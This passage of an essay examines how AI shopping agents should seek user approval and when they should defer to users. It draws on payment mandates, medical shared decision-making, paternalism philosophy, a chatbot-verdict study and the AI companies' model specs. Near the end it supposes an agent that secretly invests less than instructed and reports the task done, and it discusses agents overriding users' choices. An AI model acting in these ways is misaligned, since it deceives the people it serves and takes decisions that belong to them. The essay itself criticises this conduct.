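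| The rejected alternative | "Flight B costs $90 more and has a 3-hour wait" | Decision aids that compare options raise knowledge in medical trials |
| The way to undo it | "You can't cancel or get a refund" | No direct test |

Only the first of these has been tested in anything close to a direct way, and the results were discouraging. The case for the others rests on related research and on the mistakes they would prevent. The assumption is probably the most valuable, because it shows the traveller the part of the agent's reasoning that could be wrong. Wright approved a Muse restaurant booking without having seen the prices, and could have caught the mistake if a line had given the typical cost of a meal.

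The form of the request may matter as much as its contents. A single "Approve" button makes it easy to agree without thinking. If the agent instead shows two flights side by side with neither selected, a traveller has to pick one, and so has to look at some difference between them. People could still tap the cheaper fare without reading the rest, and it would take an experiment to find out how many do.

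An approval is informed only if it rests on an informed preference, and a provider can't tell whether it does from a tap on a button. The provider could estimate how often users understand what they are buying by asking a small random sample, right after they approve, "Can you get your money back if you cancel?" It could also copy Anthropic's method and occasionally show volunteers a request with the wrong date or an inflated price, without making the purchase. If 80% approved it anyway, the provider would know that its approval screen was failing to protect most of them from such errors.

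### Signed, but not necessarily understood

Payment companies need to know whether a user permitted a purchase, especially if the user later disputes it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, offers a common format for recording that permission. It uses "mandates", digital documents whose cryptographic signatures let others verify who signed them and whether anyone has altered them since.

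As Google first described the protocol, a user who is present at checkout signs a cart mandate, which lists the exact items and the price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later instead signs an intent mandate, which describes what to buy, has an expiry date, and can restrict the agent to certain sellers or products. A third document shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part in the purchase.

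These records can settle some important disputes. If an agent spends $1,400 under a signed mandate for $1,200, or buys from a seller the user excluded, the mandate shows that the agent exceeded its permission. If a thief tries to use the agent, there should be no valid signature.

Suppose the Melbourne traveller signs an intent mandate for "the cheapest flight to Washington, D.C., under $1,200". Flight A meets every condition. The mandate proves that the traveller allowed the purchase, but it would look the same whether they had compared both fares and read the refund terms or had signed after two seconds. In Google's original design, the intent mandate had an optional field for requiring refundable items, which was off by default. A traveller who assumed the ticket was flexible would have had no reason to look for that field.

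The shopping agent also writes the description of what the user wants, and the user confirms it. If the agent has misunderstood, the user has to notice the error in a fluent summary, and Anthropic's experiment gives little reason to expect they will.

A better record would include what the user saw. A record that the traveller chose Flight A with Flight B and the refund terms on the same screen would be stronger evidence of an informed preference than a signature on A alone. It wouldn't prove that the traveller read the screen, but it would reveal when an agent never showed the terms, which is the kind of avoidable ignorance a provider can most easily prevent.

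### Banks and regulators

Banks have been more worried about fraud than about misunderstanding. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a coalition of global banks cautioned in September 2026 that shopping agents could expose card details, weaken payment security and outpace consumer protections. Signed mandates address part of that concern, but they would not help a traveller who approved a ticket they had misunderstood.

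In a December 2025 review of developments in AI, including agents, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, warned that close ties between AI products and existing digital platforms could make consumers less able or less willing to switch providers. An agent that has spent a year learning a user's preferences is hard to leave. The user may put up with it asking too many questions or favouring certain sellers if they can't transfer what it has learned to another agent.

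The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has published guidance for businesses that use AI agents. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, explains that a business is responsible for how an agent deals with its customers, even if another company developed the AI. The guidance does not discuss whether an AI agent is an "agent" in the legal sense or raise concerns about the validity of contracts an AI makes when buying for a consumer.

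That silence doesn't settle the law, but it doesn't help a traveller who hopes to cancel Flight A on the grounds that the agent never mentioned the refund terms. The rule about responsibility may help them more, because a business that is responsible for its agent's conduct has a reason to check what customers understood when they pressed "Approve", particularly if its records show that they press it 97% of the time.

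## Who should decide, and when should the agent defer to the user?

A traveller who approves Flight A has allowed the purchase, but the agent may have made most of the decision by finding the flights, dropping nearly all of them and recommending one. The traveller may have wanted that, or may have meant to hand over far less. Doctors have long faced the same question about how much of a decision their patients want to leave to them.

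### Three ways to divide a decision

Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997), in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter*, give shared decision making four characteristics. At least two people take part, both share information, both try to build a consensus about the treatment, and they agree on which treatment to carry out. Their follow-up, *Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* (1999), compares this with a paternalistic model, in which the doctor decides, and an informed model, in which the doctor supplies the facts and the patient decides alone. For the Melbourne flights, the three models would look like this:

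| Model | What the agent does | What the traveller does |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Picks Flight C because it thinks a refund is worth having | Goes along with it |
| Informed | Lists the fares, waits and refund terms without recommending anything | Weighs them and picks |
| Shared | Gives the terms, asks what matters and suggests a flight | Says what matters, questions the suggestion, then accepts it or picks another |

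The follow-up also divides a decision into steps (exchanging information, weighing it and choosing) and allows for approaches between the three models. A doctor and patient can switch approach partway through a consultation. A user can likewise hand over some steps and keep others. For example, the agent could narrow 41 flights to three, and the user could then choose one.

The requirement that both sides agree suits an agent less well than a surgeon. It makes sense that a surgeon must agree to an operation, since they have to perform it. But if an agent had to agree to every purchase, it would have a veto over how people spend their money.

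### Three talks about one flight

In *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017) turn the shared model into three steps that a doctor can learn. In "team talk", the doctor explains that there is a choice, offers support and asks about the patient's goals. In "option talk", the doctor and patient compare the alternatives, including their benefits and harms. In "decision talk", the doctor helps the patient reach an informed preference and make a decision based on it. The doctor can return to an earlier step at any point.

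Suppose the traveller asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent could start with team talk: "You have a few choices, and the cheapest flight has some drawbacks. I can help you compare them. What do you need from this trip?" The traveller replies, "I've got a meeting the morning after I land, and I'm paying for this myself."

The agent moves on to option talk: "Flight A is $1,100 with a 19-hour wait, and B is $1,190 with a 3-hour wait. Neither is refundable. C is $1,250 with a 7-hour wait, and you can cancel for a full refund." The traveller says, "I didn't know the cheap one was nonrefundable."

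In decision talk, the agent asks, "What matters most to you for this trip?" The traveller answers, "Being awake for that meeting. The date is fixed, so I won't be cancelling." The agent says, "Then I'd suggest B. It costs $90 more than A and saves you 16 hours of waiting. Shall I book it, or do you want to think it over?"

The whole exchange takes about a minute, which is reasonable for a $1,190 ticket and too long for a sandwich.

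Professionals tend to spend little time on team talk, the first step. *How shared is decision‐making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation?* describes meetings at which cancer specialists discussed a case with the patient present. Of the remarks that fitted the model, 78% were option talk, 17% were decision talk and 5% were team talk. The specialists told patients that the decision was theirs but didn't explicitly invite them to join the conversation. An agent that answers a request with a list of flights also goes straight to option talk.

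The model is based on professional opinion rather than trials of whether patients made better choices. Elwyn and colleagues consulted 19 experts, then surveyed 153 people from groups interested in the subject, seven of whom described themselves as patients. Of 316 practising doctors who saw the revised model, 59% thought it could help in practice.

### What doctors think patients want

Doctors call a decision preference-sensitive when the best of several reasonable options depends on what the patient cares about. But doctors can badly misjudge what patients care about. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, by Mulley and colleagues, cites research in which doctors thought 71% of women with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of the patients did. Doctors also thought 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would rate living as long as possible as a top priority,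 but only 59% of the patients did. Treating many patients had not taught these doctors what patients wanted, perhaps because a patient who has the wrong operation may never find out that another would have suited them better.

An agent that learns from millions of purchases could make the same mistake, since most buyers of a poor ticket never complain. It should therefore defer to the traveller about how much a 19-hour wait matters. But it shouldn't defer about facts, so if the traveller insists that Flight A is refundable, the agent should show them the fare rules.

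### How much control do people want?

Researchers often use the Control Preferences Scale, developed by the nursing researcher Lesley Degner and colleagues, to measure how much control patients want over treatment decisions. Patients rank five cards that describe roles ranging from making the decision alone, through sharing it, to leaving it entirely to the doctor.

In a 1992 study, Degner and Sloan surveyed 436 people recently diagnosed with cancer, and 59% wanted doctors to choose their treatment. Among 482 members of the public, 64% thought they would want to choose it themselves if they got cancer. People may be poor at predicting how much control they will want when they face a real decision, though the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as age.

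Later studies found more interest in sharing. Singh and colleagues (2010) pooled results from 3,491 cancer patients in the United States and Canada. About 26% wanted to decide themselves, 49% to share the decision and 25% to leave it to the doctor. Only 61% said they had played the role they wanted. *Psychosocial barriers and cultural contexts in chemotherapy decision-making* cites an American survey in which 39% of cancer patients preferred an "actively cooperative" role and 34% preferred to decide jointly.

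Elwyn and colleagues point out that a patient who wants the doctor to choose may still want to know the options. An agent should therefore ask separately what the user wants to hear about and what they want to decide. It should also ask again from time to time, because a user who says "just book it" may not yet know that there is anything to decide. In their 2012 paper, Elwyn and colleagues note that some patients turn down a role in the decision at first, and decision aids make people less likely to leave the choice to a clinician.

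### A hundred and forty thousand messages

People already ask chatbots to make personal decisions for them. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied how often, using a typology that pairs each request for a verdict with a request for help in reaching one. The examples here are invented:

| Task | Asking for a verdict | Asking for help |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Interpreter: "Is my sister angry with me?" | Contextualizer: "What else could her message mean?" |
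| Judging what is right | Evaluator: "Was it selfish to say no?" | Deliberator: "How might she and I see this differently?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Which job should I take?" | Strategist: "How could I compare these jobs?" |
| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write her an apology" | Editor: "Make my apology shorter" |

A language model sorted about 68,000 messages from two public collections into these roles or none of them. People asked for a verdict more than 90% of the time when they wanted to understand someone or judge what was right, but asked for a decision only about 45% of the time when they were choosing what to do.

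The researchers also recruited 52 American adults who let the same kind of software label their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. For a given person, the odds that a personal question was a request for a verdict rose by about 40% a year. Such requests did not clearly rise as a share of all messages, partly because people asked for less ghost-writing.

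Participants were poor judges of their own habits. Before seeing the results, they ranked the roles in which they used AI, and only 12 of the 52 put their most frequent role first. Across the group, decision-maker was the most common role in the messages, but participants ranked it third. Deliberator was the second least common, but they ranked it second.

After seeing the report, 23 people said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and 4 wanted to use it more. When asked for one change they would make, 19 planned to ask for fewer verdicts. The report's wording may have encouraged this, because it called the two styles "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and the second sounds more admirable. Cheng and colleagues did not check whether anyone changed.

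Only six participants leaned towards wanting an AI that told them what to do, while 22 leaned towards wanting help to reach their own conclusion and 24 wanted an equal balance of the two. But people may like a verdict when they get one. In a separate test with 198 people, raters chose the less directive of two answers only 46% of the time.

How a chatbot responds also seems to affect how often people ask it for verdicts. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed whatever they said, one that contradicted them, or a balanced one that did neither. Requests for verdicts made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the contradicting one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Flattery can't be the whole explanation, since contradiction had a similar effect. Perhaps people ask for more verdicts from any chatbot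 that freely offers opinions.

People who ask for a verdict may not follow it, and the researchers did not measure what they did next. They also excluded tasks that an AI carries out itself. Someone who asks a chatbot which job to take still has to send the resignation letter, whereas an agent could send it for them.

### Mill's bridge

Philosophers have long debated when anyone may override an adult's choice for that adult's own good. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide.

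Joel Feinberg developed this into soft paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). On this view, others may interfere with a choice that harms only the chooser if the choice is substantially involuntary. They may also interfere for long enough to find out whether it is. Ignorance, pressure, drunkenness and severe distress can all make a choice less voluntary. The graver and more permanent the harm, the more certain one should be that the choice is voluntary.

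Hard paternalists would sometimes override voluntary choices too. Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people predictably make choices that work against their own goals, and that preventing some of those choices helps them get what they want.

Relational accounts start from the observation that people make decisions with and through others. Elwyn and colleagues draw on this idea when they warn that patients can feel abandoned if a doctor hands them all the responsibility. Leaving someone to decide alone therefore doesn't always respect their choice.

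Much of this debate concerns governments, which can forbid things. An agent that declines to buy something usually leaves the user free to buy it another way, so its refusal is less serious than a ban. That would change if people did most of their shopping through two or three agents with the same rules.

### "You choose"

Suppose the traveller looks at the three flights and says, "You choose." A defender of autonomy can argue that delegating is itself a choice. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), denies that having more choices is always better. Someone planning a holiday has dozens of decisions to make and may want to think about only two of them. An agent that keeps asking about the others after being told to choose is ignoring a clear instruction.

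However, the traveller may not know what they are delegating. If they think they can cancel any of the flights, then by Feinberg's standard they have not fully consented to the agent picking a nonrefundable one. The reason for delegating matters too. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants explained, "I doubt myself a LOT". Another asked AI to decide when under stress and went back to working things out alone once life was normal. A friend would respond differently to self-doubt than to a lack of interest in flights. On a relational account, an agent should do the same, though it may have trouble telling the two reasons apart.

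For this ticket, the agent can make the choice and then check with the traveller before buying: "I'd go for B. It's $1,190 with a 3-hour wait, and you can't get the money back. Shall I buy it?" Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to a coin flip reflected what they had already wanted. Similarly, a traveller who is disappointed to hear "B" may learn that they had a preference after all. For a minor decision, such as which sandwich to order, the agent should choose without checking.

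### A tired traveller picks the long wait

Suppose the traveller has said that arriving rested matters most, but then picks Flight A, with its 19-hour wait. The best argument for the agent buying it without comment is that the earlier statement may be wrong. How important people say something is depends on how they are asked, and a choice between real flights may reveal more than a general remark about rest. People are also entitled to change their minds without explaining why to the agent.

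The best argument for checking first is that the traveller may have misread the screen. They might have thought 19 hours was the length of the whole journey, or tapped the wrong row. In the colon cancer experiments, some people who said they would rather have a colostomy than die still picked the treatment with more deaths. Feinberg holds that a choice based on a mistake about what one is choosing is not fully voluntary, so checking respects the person's autonomy.

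One question is enough: "You said you wanted to arrive rested, and Flight A has a 19-hour wait. Do you still want it?" If the traveller says yes, the agent should buy A. Asking again would pressure the traveller without giving them new information. The agent also shouldn't conclude from one purchase that the traveller no longer cares about rest, because they may have another reason for choosing A, such as a friend who lives near the layover airport.

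### "Spare me the small print"

A user may refuse to hear the facts, and medicine generally lets patients do this. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, choose not to take the genetic test that would show whether they will develop it. Someone can reasonably decide that knowing would make their life worse, and a doctor who told them anyway would seriously wrong them.

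The philosopher Rosamond Rhodes argues against a right to ignorance. She says autonomous decisions require relevant information, so people can't appeal to autonomy to avoid it. A more practical problem with flights is that travellers may not know what kind of information they are refusing. Someone who doesn't want to hear the small print is probably thinking of baggage rules, and may not suspect that it includes a term that could cost them $1,190.

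When a user declines information, the agent's response should depend on the reason. A traveller who finds terms and conditions boring loses almost nothing by reading the word "nonrefundable", so the agent should include it in the approval request and leave out the other terms. But if a user orders a genetic test and asks not to see one of the results, the information itself could hurt them. The agent should then describe only the kind of result it is holding back, confirm once that the user doesn't want to see it, and keep it hidden.

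Relational accounts suggest that someone else could read the terms instead. A traveller who hates paperwork may have a partner who doesn't, and the agent can offer to send the partner a copy.

### Eighty thousand dollars on one coin

The hardest case is a choice that could ruin the user and nobody else. Suppose a 58-year-old with no dependants tells an agent to move all $80,000 of their retirement savings into one newly launched cryptocurrency. The purchase is legal, and the agent has explained that the coin could become worthless.

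There is a strong case for deferring because the money belongs to the user, who understands the risk. The user may also have reasons the agent can't assess, such as a pension elsewhere or a view that a modest retirement isn't worth having. If a company decides which gambles are too foolish, it decides for millions of people at once, so its mistakes would affect more people than those of a single overbearing adviser.

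Conly's argument supports the opposite conclusion. This person presumably saved for decades because they wanted a comfortable old age, and the purchase is a terrible way to get one. Losing everything would also leave them with fewer choices for the rest of their life, so even someone who cares only about autonomy has a reason to hesitate. And the choice may harm other people, because a brother or a friend could end up paying the rent.

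Soft paternalism supports a delay, because the agent can't tell from a typed instruction whether the user is drunk, in a manic episode or following a scammer's orders, and the loss would be large and permanent. The agent should ask where the idea came from, suggest a smaller amount and propose that the user wait a day, preferably talking to someone they trust before deciding. The price could rise overnight, but the cost of waiting is small here compared with the possible loss.

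If the user comes back the next day, sober and unpressured, and repeats the instruction, soft paternalism no longer justifies stopping them. A provider might still bar its agents from making this kind of purchase, just as a surgeon can refuse to operate, but the agent must then say so plainly. Quietly investing $8,000 and reporting that the job was done would be much worse than refusing or obeying.

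The same reasoning supports a firmer response when someone's life is at risk. A person in a suicidal crisis is often in a state that Feinberg would regard as undermining voluntary choice, so an agent should decline to help with a suicide plan and direct them to people who can help.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It can object to a user's approach, but should then usually follow it. It should also give weight to the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy.

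OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its GPT models, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act sensibly when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the spec's five main values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

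The revised Spec addresses the gap between what people ask for and what they would want on reflection. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT should consider how a user might respond to relevant facts or overlooked consequences. For example, it can point out that someone might regret sending an angry email. But GPT should not act on its prediction of what the user would choose as though the user had already chosen. An agent therefore should not buy Flight C just because it predicts the traveller would want it if they knew about refunds. It has to tell them about refunds and let them choose.

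The companies reach similar conclusions in different ways. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh autonomy against wellbeing in each case. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, published before the revision, argues for a chain of command in which models follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI reasons that if models decided which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. Mowshowitz sees the same contrast between the two documents and says OpenAI relies on rules of action and Anthropic on character.

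Anthropic accepts users' reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection, so a person who asks for code doesn't have to sit through a programming lesson. Under the same rule, an agent could accept "you choose" from a traveller who is glad to be rid of the task. The rule less clearly supports the reliance of the 19 people in Cheng and colleagues' study who, after seeing their own messages, wanted to ask for fewer verdicts.

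OpenAI also added guidance on memory. As Mowshowitz describes it, GPT should use a person's history to adjust its help, but should not generalise too far from it or let it override the details of a request. Even if a traveller's last three tickets were nonrefundable, an agent should therefore still buy a refundable one when asked. Another change has GPT control and report the side effects of its actions by default, unless the user overrides this. That gives users more control, but it also lets them turn off reports of side effects they might have wanted to know about.

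Neither document guarantees how an agent will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, because many people regret sending one and waiting an hour does little harm. A more instructive example would show what OpenAI wants an agent to do when a user has heard the risks, waited a day, and still wants to put $80,000 into one coin.
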